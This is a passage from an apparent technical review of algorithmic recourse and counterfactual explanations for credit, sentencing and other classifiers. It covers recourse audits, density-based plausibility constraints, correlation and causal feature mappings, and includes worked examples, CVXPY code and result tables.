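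The first experiment used data on 30,000 credit card customers to train nine logistic regression models that differed only in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The penalty had little effect on prediction error but a large effect on recourse. With weak penalties, everyone had recourse. Stronger penalties removed changeable features from the model, which left some people without recourse and raised the median cost of recourse for the others from 0.20 to 0.39.

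To find the cause, the researchers compared audits in which a given feature was fixed with audits in which it could change. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, which a person can change by waiting.

Another experiment used data on 150,000 borrowers to test the effect of leaving young adults out of the training data. One model was trained on borrowers of all ages and the other only on those aged 35 or over, and both approved 10 per cent of cases. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

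The results of an audit depend on the limits set on how far each feature can change. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that strict assumptions do not lead to false findings of no recourse and unrealistic changes show up as high costs instead. They also propose a quick test: a linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only changeable features and does not predict the same class for everyone. This holds only if people can change the features without limit. In the loan example, the applicant can change both income and debt, but she has no recourse within the limits set.

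### Rules that link features

Audits that leave out rules linking several features can miss most of the people without recourse. Kothari and colleagues listed every point that each person could reach and checked the model's prediction at each one. This method works for any model with discrete features. On the home-equity data, 22 per cent of the people whom a logistic regression rejected had no recourse. When an audit enforced only whole numbers and one-way changes, recourse seemed possible for about 99 per cent of those rejected.

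The share of rejected people who have no recourse also depends on the choice of model. On these data it was 31 per cent for a random forest and 22 per cent for a boosted-tree model, although the two predicted about equally well.

Kothari and colleagues also give a way to prove that someone has recourse without searching for a counterfactual. Suppose a loan applicant can reach the points of 5 per cent of the people in the data who repaid their loans. If the model wrongly rejects fewer than 5 per cent of all those who repaid, it must accept at least one of these points.

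### Groups with fixed predictions

An audit of existing applicants gives little information about whether future ones will have recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore look for whole groups in which nobody has recourse. Suppose every loan applicant can raise income by at most 8 and cut debt by at most 5, which together add at most 1.8 points to their score. Applicants with an income of at most 41 and a debt of at least 10 all score −1.9 or less, so none of them can get the loan.

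The ReVer method finds the largest such box for a linear model. It treats both a person's current features and the change to them as unknowns, so a single certificate of infeasibility covers everyone in the box. Searching for the box and the certificate's multipliers together makes the program non-convex, because the multipliers are multiplied by the unknown limits of the box. However, the size of the program does not depend on the number of people in the data. Checking a region took less than five seconds on average.

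Farkas' lemma applies only to continuous variables, and the home-equity data have 42 yes-or-no features. Covering every combination of their values separately would take more than four trillion certificates. Lawless and colleagues prove that these features can be treated as continuous under many common rules, because every corner of the permitted region then has whole-number coordinates and a linear score is highest at a corner. Only two of the rules for these data were not of this kind, so four certificates were enough.

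The researchers divided people into regions by features they cannot change, such as age, and asked whether everyone in a region had recourse. The table compares ReVer with a check of the people in the training data.

| Data set | Regions | Everyone has recourse, ReVer | Everyone has recourse, training data | Regions where the training data missed someone | Missed someone in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
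| Home-equity credit | 155 | 54.2% | 91.6% | 37.4% | 1.9% |
| Consumer credit | 715 | 60.1% | 72.2% | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Twitter bots | 20 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The last column is much lower for the two credit data sets because most of the missed cases were possible applicants who did not appear in the test data. A lender with millions of applicants would see more of these cases.

Since ReVer needs no data about individuals, outsiders can audit any published linear model. Lawless and colleagues used it to test a Pennsylvania sentencing score that predicts reoffending from 37 features. They kept age and gender fixed but allowed everything else to change, including the whole criminal record, and still found two groups that could never be rated low-risk. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a prediction that every male defendant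 under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record.

ReVer's boxes are easy to read, but there can be many of them. Each of the three data sets had at least 100 boxes, despite having fewer than 50 features. Extending the method to tree ensembles would require programs too large to solve.

### Testing by sampling

Cheon and colleagues use sampling instead of proof, and their method works for any model and for continuous features. They draw random permitted changes and count how many alter the prediction. If none of 29 sampled changes alters it, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent of all permitted changes would. This shows that successful changes are rare, but some may still exist.

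They applied the test to a model that predicts rearrest, using data on 29,400 people released in New York State. The test classed the prediction as fixed for 17.3 per cent of the people predicted to be rearrested, even though the permitted changes included clearing their prior arrests. The test used a threshold of 1 per cent, so this figure could include people for whom a few rare combinations of changes would alter the prediction.

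To find the cause, they relaxed one rule at a time and measured how many more changes succeeded. This gives information similar to a certificate's multipliers but doesn't require the problem to be convex. Allowing age at release or the record of drug abuse to change had the largest effect.

In other settings, fixed predictions are desirable. A bot should not be able to escape detection by editing its profile, so Cheon and colleagues also used their test to choose a bot detector that is hard to evade. When they sampled from a convex relaxation of the permitted changes, the chosen model seemed impossible to evade, but under the true rules 57 per cent of its predictions could be evaded. Since a relaxation contains every permitted change, a complete search of it would have found these cases. Sampling probably missed them because most of the sampled changes were not permitted.

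### Training models to provide recourse

Developers can also build recourse into a model. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted trees until a requested share of rejected people have a proven way to change the decision within a fixed limit on effort. For each person, the method goes through the trees one by one and chooses a branch that she can still reach. It adds the lowest score she could get on that branch to a running total, and keeps only the permitted changes that lead there. If the final total is positive, every remaining change gets her accepted.

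In simulated deployments, CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70 per cent of rejected people in 11 of 12 settings, while RABIT, an earlier method, could do so in 2. At equal accuracy, CERBO raised the recourse ratio from 0.90 to 0.99 on the home-equity data and from 0.64 to 0.77 on bail data.

Farkas' lemma can prove that no counterfactual exists, whereas a positive total in CERBO proves that a person has recourse. A negative total is inconclusive, because a different choice of branches might have succeeded. The bank therefore still needs a complete search before it can tell someone that nothing she can do will change the decision.

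## Learning plausibility limits from data

Writing rules by hand takes time, and an expert can easily forget one, as with the house whose floors did not add up. In their 2020 paper, Artelt and Hammer propose learning one general rule from the training data instead. The data show which combinations of features are common in the target class, so the program can require the counterfactual to be one of them:

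minimise θ(x', x) subject to h(x') = y' and p(x') ≥ δ.

Here p is the target class's estimated probability density, and the threshold δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) argues that minimising distance alone amounts to assuming that counterfactuals come from a ball around the original input, regardless of how the real data are distributed.

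The density constraint replaces only plausibility rules, so actionability constraints still have to come from people.

### From a density to an ellipsoid

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually a Gaussian one, on every training case and adds up the bumps. A Gaussian mixture uses fewer and larger bumps. With m components, its density is

p_GMM(x') = π₁N(x'; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_mN(x'; μ_m, Σ_m),

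where N is the normal density, component j has mean μ_j and covariance matrix Σ_j, and the weights π_j add up to 1.

Neither estimate gives a convex constraint, because the dense region can consist of separate islands. Take a single feature and a target class with two components, at 6 and 10, each with weight 0.5 and variance 1. The density is 0.20 at both means but only 0.054 at their midpoint, 8. With a threshold of 0.06, the two means are allowed and the midpoint is not. A kernel density estimate can have as many islands as there are training cases. (With an arbitrary plausibility test, the problem can be NP-complete even for a linear model, as the section on tree ensembles and neural networks noted.)

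Artelt and Hammer replace the sum with its largest term:

p̂(x') = the largest of π_jN(x'; μ_j, Σ_j) over all components j.

This is at least δ exactly when some component reaches δ on its own. Taking the logarithm of that component's density and multiplying by −2 gives

(x' − μ_j)ᵀΣ_j⁻¹(x' − μ_j) ≤ r_j², where r_j² = 2 log(π_j/δ) − d log 2π − log det Σ_j

and d is the number of features. An inverse covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so this quadratic constraint is convex. It describes a solid ellipsoid around the component's mean, longest in the direction in which the component varies most.

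For the component at 6 and a threshold of 0.05, r² = 2 log 10 − log 2π = 2.77, so x' must lie within 1.66 of 6. Suppose the original input is 1 and the model assigns the target class to inputs of 3 or more. The closest counterfactual without the density constraint is 3, and the constraint moves it to 4.34. This increases the change to the input from 2 to 3.34, or by 67 per cent.

A component can also disappear. With a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 1, its density peaks at 0.04, below the threshold, so r² is negative and the ellipsoid is empty. An entire group that makes up a tenth of the accepted applicants would then count as implausible, so it is worth checking which components a threshold removes before using it.

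### What the approximation leaves out

All the terms in the mixture are non-negative, so their sum is at least as large as the largest of them. None of the m terms exceeds the largest, so the sum is at most m times as large. Together,

p̂(x') ≤ p_GMM(x') ≤ m·p̂(x').

The left inequality implies that every point satisfying the constraint has a mixture density of at least δ, but some points with that density violate the constraint. In the example with a threshold of 0.05, the point 8 has a mixture density of 0.054 and should be allowed. But each component contributes only 0.027, so the program excludes it, along with everything else between 7.66 and 8.34.

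The right-hand inequality limits the resulting error. A point with a mixture density of at least δ has p̂ ≥ δ/m, so a second run with the threshold δ/m allows every acceptable point and some unacceptable ones. The distance it finds is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the closest acceptable point. In the example, the second run returns 3.96, so the closest acceptable point is between 3.96 and 4.34 away.

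Dividing the threshold by m adds 2 log m to r_j². With two components, this adds 1.4, which is large compared with 2.77. The increase matters much less with 40 features, because the left side of the constraint then averages 40 for cases drawn from the component.

The same approximation would turn a kernel density estimate into one ball per training case. But with 1,000 cases, the true density could be up to 1,000 times the approximate one, so the program could exclude most of the acceptable points. The approximation works best with a few large components.

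### Counting the programs

Each ellipsoid is convex, so solving one program per region works here too. If the target region also consists of several pieces, each combination of a component and a piece needs its own program. With five components, a two-class linear model needs 5 programs, a model with three target prototypes needs 15, and a decision tree with 50 accepting leaves needs 250.

Each program is also a little harder to solve, because the ellipsoid turns an LP or QP into a convex QCQP. For decision trees, clipping each feature separately no longer gives the closest point in a leaf, because the ellipsoid limits all the features jointly.

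In CVXPY, with the variables from the earlier sections, the loop for a linear model is:

```
best, answer = np.inf, None
for pi, mu, Sigma in components:      # mixture fitted to the target class
    r2 = (2 * np.log(pi / delta) - len(mu) * np.log(2 * np.pi)
          - np.linalg.slogdet(Sigma)[1])
    if r2 < 0:
        continue                      # this component never reaches delta
    dense = cp.quad_form(x_cf - mu, np.linalg.inv(Sigma)) <= r2
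    problem = cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(distance), constraints + [dense])
    problem.solve()
    if problem.status == "optimal" and problem.value < best:
        best, answer = problem.value, x_cf.value
```

### The price in distance

Artelt and Hammer tested the density constraint on five data sets with softmax regression and decision trees, using 4-fold cross-validation. For each test case, they picked a random target class and computed one counterfactual with the constraint and one without, both under the Manhattan distance. They measured the counterfactuals' densities with a separate kernel density estimate. The table gives medians, with densities as natural logarithms.

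| Model | Data set | Log-density, without | Log-density, with | Distance, without | Distance, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Iris | −34.55 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 4.06 |
| Softmax | Digits | −164.03 | −112.40 | 36.74 | 110.10 |
| Softmax | Wine | −82.31 | −37.58 | 5.19 | 49.59 |
| Softmax | Breast cancer | −46.52 | −27.0 | 33.26 | 81.47 |
| Softmax | House prices | −39.51 | −38.12 | 5.0 | 9.54 |
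| Tree | Iris | −40.55 | −0.73 | 1.19 | 4.06 |
| Tree | Digits | −170.25 | −110.48 | 36.69 | 114.78 |
| Tree | Wine | −102.44 | −34.38 | 3.92 | 66.92 |
| Tree | Breast cancer | −43.44 | −25.55 | 0.01 | 22.27 |
| Tree | House prices | −40.49 | −37.84 | 0.01 | 14.92 |

Both density and distance rose in every row. For wine under softmax regression, the distance grew almost tenfold. For house prices under the same model, it nearly doubled, while the density rose only about fourfold, far less than in the other rows. The distances of 0.01 for two of the trees show why some constraint is necessary, because nobody would notice such small changes.

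Computing time rose from about 30 to 70 milliseconds per case in the example the paper gives.

Part of the extra distance comes from a strict threshold. Artelt and Hammer set δ to the median density of the target class's training cases, so half of those real cases would fall below it. In the one-dimensional example, thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 give counterfactuals of 3.55, 4.34 and 4.82. A threshold below about 0.002 has no effect and leaves the counterfactual at 3, while at 0.2 no counterfactual exists.

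The paper also shows images of digits, where most counterfactuals computed without the constraint still look like the original digit, while most computed with it look like the requested one. Artelt and Hammer point out that inspecting a few images does not replace a user study, which they left for later.

### When the model drops out

In the one-dimensional example, the counterfactual is 4.34 whether the class boundary is at 2, 3 or 4. Artelt and Hammer prove a general version of this result. If a model classifies the original input correctly and assigns the target class to the closest point at which that class has a density of at least δ, then that point is the plausible counterfactual. Every model that meets these conditions therefore has the same plausible counterfactual.

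The proof uses the same argument as for the domain rules. If an optimal answer found without the class constraint satisfies that constraint, it is also optimal with it.

Artelt and Hammer see a practical advantage in this, because it shows when the class constraint is unnecessary. They suggest checking whether the model correctly classifies the training cases nearest to x. A more direct check is to solve the problem without the class constraint and run the solution through the model. If the model assigns it to the target class, it is also optimal for the problem with the constraint, whether the model is a linear classifier or a large neural network. If the model assigns it to another class, its distance from x is still a lower bound on the optimal distance. Someone who can only query the model could also run this check, given data from which to estimate the density.

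The theorem is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the model. An applicant who learns that 4.34 would have been enough cannot tell whether the bank would already have accepted 2. Her explanation describes typical members of the target class, and it could stay the same even if the bank replaced its model. She also learns nothing about the model's odd behaviour in sparse regions, which might have given her grounds to contest the decision.

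The experiment gives some support for the theorem's relevance. On the iris data, the two models' median distances were 1.80 and 1.19 without the density constraint and 4.06 for both with it. On the digits data, the distances were closer to each other without the constraint (36.74 and 36.69) than with it (110.10 and 114.78), so they don't support the theorem's relevance, although Artelt and Hammer interpret them as support. The digit images are better evidence, because the two models' counterfactuals looked different without the constraint and almost identical with it. On the other three data sets, the distances still differed between models with the density constraint, so the class constraint presumably still mattered.

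If the boundary in the example were at 5, the class constraint would move the plausible counterfactual from 4.34 to 5. This gap would show that the model rejects inputs typical of the target class. A bank can check for such a gap by solving the problem with and without the class constraint. With little extra computation, it can also show applicants the closest counterfactual next to the plausible one.

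### Stability

In 2021, Artelt and colleagues raised the concern that similar people may get very different explanations. They found that plausible counterfactuals are more stable than the closest ones. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature and measured the median Manhattan distance between the counterfactuals of the original and noisy inputs. The ranges in the table cover softmax regression, a decision tree and a prototype model. The third column gives the average Manhattan length of the noise, which is 0.8 times the number of features.

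| Data set | Features | Length of the noise | Shift, closest | Shift, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

As with linear models, the closest counterfactuals kept most of the noise, so they moved about as far as the inputs did. The density constraint removed most of the shift on the wine data but only 4 to 8 per cent of it on the breast cancer data, probably because the researchers reduced the breast cancer data to five dimensions for the model. If the density also applies only to those five, noise in the other 25 directions carries over unchanged to the counterfactual. When the researchers blanked out up to half of the features instead of adding noise, plausible counterfactuals were again more stable than the closest ones.

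Much of the gain in stability is geometric. If the dense region is a ball of radius r and the input lies a distance D outside it, a small sideways shift of the input moves the closest point of the ball only r/(r + D) times as far. In the earlier example, where r = 1.66 and D = 3.34, this ratio is about a third. The counterfactual is therefore more stable when the dense region is smaller or farther away. A method that gave every applicant the same counterfactual would be perfectly stable, so stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

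### What user studies found

Few researchers have asked people which counterfactuals they find more useful. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites a survey of 100 studies on counterfactual methods, of which 21 per cent included a user evaluation and only 7 per cent used one to compare algorithms.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals. Participants played a 12-round game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. After every two rounds, the players saw which choices would have given a better result. One group received closest counterfactuals and the other received plausible ones, which in this study meant combinations that occurred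 in the training data. The game did not use the density constraint.

Among the 74 participants whose data passed the quality checks, those given closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than those given plausible ones, although the researchers had expected the plausible group to learn more. Averaged over all rounds, the difference was not significant. The groups were equally fast, identified the relevant plants about equally well, and gave the explanations similar usefulness ratings. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change from one's own choice may itself feel plausible, and that larger differences may be harder to take in.

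The game could hardly have shown a benefit from realism, though, because players had no way of knowing what a realistic alien diet looks like. The full data set also contained every combination of leaves equally often. Kuhl and colleagues drew 10,922 rows from it, enough to cover at most a third of the 32,768 combinations, so the "implausible" ones were missing only by chance. The study therefore measures how much worse people do when counterfactuals are further away. The result might be different for loan applicants, who know which combinations of income and debt are realistic.

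In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals on the more familiar subjects of mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven computed measures, including a simple measure of plausibility, the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training cases. Correlations between the measures and the ratings were generally weak and varied strongly between data sets, and combining several measures did not reliably predict the ratings better.

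With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. All the counterfactuals also came from one method that already favours typical cases, so few of them may have been truly implausible. Even so, a higher density score is poor evidence that people will find an explanation more plausible.

### Densities for mixed data and neural networks

Gaussian mixtures do not suit categorical features, and the convex programs cover only models with convex pieces. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) removes both limits by giving up convexity. A sum-product network builds a joint density from simple distributions of single features. Its product nodes multiply the densities of separate groups of features, and its sum nodes take weighted averages of alternative densities, as a Gaussian mixture does.

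Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, which is linear. At a sum node, the method keeps only the largest term, the same approximation that Artelt and Hammer use. This never overestimates the log-density, and at each sum node it underestimates it by at most the logarithm of the number of terms. In experiments, the average error for the whole network was between 0.09 and 0.53.

Solving one program per component is no longer practical when mixtures are multiplied together, because the product of 20 two-component mixtures has about a million components. LiCE instead solves a mixed-integer program that uses binary variables to choose the largest terms. The program can also include a ReLU network and rules about actionability. If the solver finishes, it returns the closest counterfactual that satisfies the approximate density limit.

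LiCE was tested on small ReLU networks and three data sets, with two minutes of solving time per case. The table shows the mean distance, weighted by the median absolute deviation, and the median computing time for different limits. As before, the limits come from the densities of training cases.

| Density limit | Give Me Some Credit | Adult (income) | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 in 0.8 s | 5.8 in 1.5 s | 4.4 in 1.6 s |
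| Lower quartile | 5.8 in 19 s | 5.7 in 11 s | 4.3 in 2.7 s |
| Median | 11.0 in 123 s | 9.7 in 18 s | 4.4 in 2.9 s |

Without a limit, the researchers took the most likely of up to ten close solutions, so the distances in the first row can be slightly above the minimum. Requiring the lower quartile did not increase the distance, but it had little effect on the average density. Requiring the median clearly raised the density on all three data sets and nearly doubled the distance on two of them. It also made the solver run out of time more often. LiCE found a counterfactual for only 60 per cent of the Give Me Some Credit cases, compared with all of them under the lower limit.

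#### Penalties instead of limits

Gradient methods can include a density term in the penalised form. *S-CFE* (Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) minimises a weighted sum of the distance, a classification loss and the negative density. Its algorithm alternates gradient steps with a projection that keeps every feature in its range and limits how many features change. Under mild conditions, it converges to a critical point, where it can no longer improve its answer locally. This point may not be the closest counterfactual, and the method does not guarantee that it reaches the target class or a minimum density.

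Sadiku and colleagues compared three versions of S-CFE with the convex density constraint, using logistic regression on data reduced to eight principal components. The outlier score compares the density around a counterfactual with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a score above 1.5 suggests an outlier.

| Data set | Method | Euclidean distance | Outlier score | Seconds per 100 cases |
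|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Convex constraint | 1.61 | 1.31 | 26.7 |
| House prices | S-CFE | 2.51–3.06 | 1.20–1.34 | 4.6–12.1 |
| Wine | Convex constraint | 1.39 | 0.99 | 22.3 |
| Wine | S-CFE | 2.09–2.15 | 0.98–0.99 | 4.5–11.4 |

S-CFE was two to six times faster than the convex method, and all its counterfactuals in this test reached the target class. They were also 50 to 90 per cent further from the original inputs, with similar outlier scores. Some of the extra distance arises because S-CFE was allowed to change only one principal component, while the convex method changed 1.1 to 1.4 on average. Changing one component can still require a person to change several things, because each component combines many of the original features.

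The convex programs cannot handle neural networks, but S-CFE reached the target class in 99.1 to 99.8 per cent of cases with a neural network on images of digits. After a search over the penalty weights, it took 0.13 to 0.55 seconds per image.

Other methods learn plausibility with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and generates new cases similar to it. *FCx* trains one with a loss that combines validity, sparsity, plausibility and causal rules. The results of such methods can depend heavily on the dataset. In Němeček and colleagues' comparison, an earlier autoencoder method found a valid counterfactual for 80 per cent of cases in the Adult dataset, 28 per cent in German credit and 1 per cent in Give Me Some Credit.

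## Features that change together

Apart from hand-written links between features, the programs so far assume that a person can change each feature without changing the others. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) calls this the independently manipulable feature assumption. It often fails because features affect each other. For example, someone who earns more usually saves more too, so a counterfactual that lists both changes overstates the effort, and one that lists only the rise in income gets the outcome wrong.

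### Optimising over actions

In their 2021 paper, Artelt and Hammer separate what a person does from what happens to her features. The program searches for an action δ, with one entry per feature, and a fixed mapping turns it into a counterfactual:

minimise θ(δ) subject to h(x') = y' and x' = x + Rδ.

The distance θ now measures the size of the action. R is the correlation matrix of the features, so if two features have a correlation of 0.5, an action that raises one by 1 also raises the other by 0.5.

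The graphical lasso estimates R from the training data by fitting the inverse of the covariance matrix, with a penalty that pushes its entries toward zero. A zero entry means that two features are unrelated once all the others are known. The correlations are usually not zero, because two features can be linked through a third, so a single action can still move many features.

For a linear model, the score of x' is w·x + b + (Rw)·δ. The class constraint is again one linear inequality, with Rw in place of w. Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.5, since people who earn more tend to borrow more, and suppose for now that both vary equally when measured in thousands. The loan model's weights of 0.1 and −0.2 become 0 and −0.15. Acting on income gains the applicant nothing, because each extra thousand comes with 0.5 of extra debt. In CVXPY, the program is:

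```
R = np.array([[1.0, 0.5], [0.5, 1.0]])
delta = cp.Variable(2)
x_new = x + R @ delta
rules = [w @ x_new + b >= 0, x_new[1] >= 0]
cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(cp.norm1(delta)), rules).solve()
print(delta.value, x_new.value)       # about [6.7, -13.3] and [40, 0]
```

The counterfactual is (40, 0), as it was without R, but the total action is now 20 instead of 10.

Correlations describe features measured in standard deviations, so the units matter. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 and debts one of 5, acting on income by 1 thousand moves debt by only 0.125, while cutting debt by 1 lowers income by 2. Cutting debt then gains nothing, and the applicant has to act on income by 26.7. The modeller must either standardise the features or rescale R.

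The program stays convex because the mapping is affine. The action halfway between two others leads to the counterfactual halfway between their counterfactuals, so if the target region is convex, the set of actions that reach it is convex too. Artelt and Hammer justify this step with the broader, false claim that a convex function of a convex function is always convex. For example, −u and δ² are both convex, but substituting δ² for u gives −δ², which is not.

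The error is harmless with an affine mapping, but it would matter if R were replaced with a curved one. For example, if an action δ raised a feature by δ², a rule that the feature rise by at least 1 would allow δ = −1 and δ = 1 but not their midpoint. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) presents a method, DANCE, that accepts both linear and non-linear dependencies between features, though only the linear ones are guaranteed to preserve convexity.

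### What the correlations change

The graphical lasso always returns an invertible matrix, so every point x' has an action that leads to it, δ = R⁻¹(x' − x). The program is therefore equivalent to minimising θ(R⁻¹(x' − x)) subject to the original class constraint. The correlations don't rule out any counterfactual and only change the value of θ for each one, as these examples with a correlation of 0.5 show.

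| Change in income and debt | Required action | Cost with R | Cost without R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | 2 |
| Income rises by 1, debt stays | (1.33, −0.67) | 2 | 1 |
| Income rises by 1, debt falls by 1 | (2, −2) | 4 | 2 |

The penalty falls for changes that follow the correlation and rises for changes that go against it. The optimisation is therefore more likely to return a typical combination of features, but it can still return an impossible one if its penalty is low enough.

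If a linear identity holds exactly in the data, as it does for the floor areas of the Ames houses, the uncorrected correlation matrix is singular and Rδ always obeys the identity. The graphical lasso's penalty makes the matrix invertible, so Rδ can violate the identity, and the modeller still has to add such identities as constraints.

The linear constraint δ_j = 0 stops the person from acting on feature j, but the feature can still change when she acts on another one. Keeping the feature itself fixed requires the constraint x'_j = x_j, which is also linear.

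Artelt and Hammer compared counterfactuals computed with and without the correlation matrix R on the iris, wine and breast cancer data, using softmax regression and GLVQ models and 3-fold cross-validation. In one iris case, the two versions changed different features. This follows from the formula, because the Manhattan distance favours the feature with the largest effective weight and R changes those weights. The experiment shows that including correlations can change the counterfactual, but it can't show whether the change is an improvement. That would require data on what happens when someone changes a feature, which these datasets don't contain.

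### Building the counterfactual from prototypes

The second version in the 2021 paper replaces the correlation matrix with a set of prototypes p_1, …, p_k. It writes the original input as a weighted sum of them and lets the action change the weights:

x = v_1p_1 + … + v_kp_k and x' = (v_1 + δ_1)p_1 + … + (v_k + δ_k)p_k.

This mapping is affine too, so the program stays convex. The aim is to keep x' inside the convex hull of the prototypes, the set of all their weighted averages. The accompanying lemma requires the final weights to sum to 1 and every δ_j to be at least 0.

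These conditions are too strict. If the original weights sum to 1, the changes must sum to 0, and because they must also be non-negative, they are all 0. The only permitted counterfactual is then the original input, which belongs to the wrong class. Requiring v_j + δ_j ≥ 0 instead keeps the final weights non-negative but lets individual weights fall, so the program can reach every point of the hull.

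For example, two prototypes might have incomes and debts of (30, 12) and (60, 6). The loan applicant at (40, 10) is then two thirds of the first plus one third of the second. Moving a weight of 0.476 from the first to the second raises her income to 54.3 and lowers her debt to 7.1, which gives a score of 0. Her debt falls by 1 for every 5 that her income rises. Under the lemma's conditions she could not move at all, because the weight of the first prototype has to fall.

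Unlike the correlation matrix, which excludes no points, this version excludes every point outside the hull. But with three prototypes and 30 features, the hull is a flat triangle that contains almost no real inputs. Writing x' = x + δ_1p_1 + … + δ_kp_k, with changes that sum to 0, allows any starting point but no longer guarantees that x' is in the hull. The hull can also include sparse areas between groups of cases, so a density threshold may still be necessary. And with more prototypes than the features require, the same input can have many sets of weights, so the measured size of the change depends on which set the modeller picks.

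### Causes have a direction

In the loan example with a correlation of 0.5, the applicant needed an action of +6.7 on income to keep it at 40, because repaying debt lowers income in the program. A correlation matrix is symmetric, so if acting on income changes debt, acting on debt must also change income, whatever the real causes are.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a similar applicant to argue for taking causal links between features into account. She has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, and the bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. Her total is $25,000 short. People here save 30 per cent of their salary, so if she earns $10,000 more, her savings rise by $3,000 and she reaches the threshold exactly. A method that ignores this link would recommend saving $5,000 more, which is about twice as large a change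 as the $10,000 raise when each is measured relative to its feature's range.

The correlation mapping leads to the wrong recommendation here. In the distribution that Karimi and colleagues use, salary and savings have a correlation of 0.97. Under the mapping, the smallest change that works is to add $3,080 to her savings, a change of 0.314 standard deviations, compared with 0.316 for raising her salary by $10,000. The program calculates that the added savings would raise her salary by $9,600. But saving more doesn't raise her salary, so she would still be $9,600 short and the bank would reject her again.

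### Linear causal models

A structural causal model has one equation per feature, which computes the feature from its direct causes and a background term specific to the person. In a linear model, let B_ij be the effect of feature j on feature i. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) describes how an action's effect depends on its type. An additive intervention shifts a feature while its causes continue to affect it, as when someone borrows from her family and keeps saving from her salary. A hard intervention sets a feature to a chosen value, and its causes no longer affect it.

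With additive interventions, each feature changes by the action on it plus the effects of changes in its causes:

x' − x = B(x' − x) + δ, so x' = x + (I − B)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the same kind of mapping as before, with (I − B)⁻¹ in place of R. If no feature indirectly causes itself, the inverse always exists and equals I + B + B² + …, where each power adds the effects of longer causal chains. In the savings example, acting on salary by 1 moves savings by 0.3, and acting on savings leaves salary alone.

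The closest counterfactual is therefore as easy to compute as without causes. The effective weights for salary and savings are 2.5 and 5, instead of the model's 1 and 5. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give a formula for the cheapest action under a quadratic cost δᵀCδ. If the person needs γ more points and q is the vector of effective weights, it is

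δ = γ·C⁻¹q/(qᵀC⁻¹q).

If a dollar of change is weighted equally for salary and savings, the applicant would raise her salary by $2,000 and directly add $4,000 to her savings, which would end up $4,600 higher in total.

Avasarala and colleagues also warn that some actions, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, raise a score without making repayment more likely. A bank can train its model to anticipate how people will respond, but that training problem can be non-convex even though each person's problem has a simple formula.

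#### Choosing what to act on

Hard interventions are more complicated. Suppose the person acts on a set S of features. Then

x'_i = x_i + δ_i for every feature i in S, and
x'_i = x_i + the sum of B_ij(x'_j − x_j) over all features j, for every other feature i.

Once S is fixed, these are linear equations in x' and δ, so the mapping is affine and the program is convex. Including feature i in S has an effect even when δ_i is 0, because it holds the feature at its current value. If the loan applicant borrows 0.5 more for every 1 that her income rises, raising her income alone does not help her get the loan. An income of 60 is enough if she also holds her debt at 10.

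Finding the best S is a combinatorial problem. Karimi and colleagues represent S with terms that are 1 for features in S and 0 for the others, and multiply the unknown changes by these terms. As with a limit on the number of changes, solving one convex program per set works when there are few possible sets. Otherwise, a mixed-integer program can choose S using one binary variable per feature. The objective also needs care because a distance based on δ gives no penalty for holding a feature in place, which Karimi and colleagues point out can take real effort or be impossible.

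The order of the changes is another choice. In an example from Kanamori and colleagues, an extra hour of work per day raises income by 4 units and lowers health by 0.5. A person who wants one more hour, 4 more units of income and 3 more of health has to improve her health by 3.5 if she does so after adding the hour, but by only 3 if she does so first. This assumes that later steps leave earlier changes intact. If the extra hour still lowered her health afterwards, her health would improve by only 2.5. With additive interventions in a linear model, the order doesn't affect the result, so there is no need to search for one.

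Karimi and colleagues tested hard interventions on German credit data, with linear causal equations fitted to four features. One rejected applicant could wait a year and ask for $800 less credit, whereas the method that ignored causes recommended waiting six years. Across 50 rejected people, the advice that ignored causes required on average 39 per cent more effort for logistic regression and 65 per cent more for a decision tree. The paper proves that the best causal action cannot require more effort, so the direction of this result was guaranteed, but the size of the gap depends on whether the fitted equations are right.

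### When the causes are uncertain

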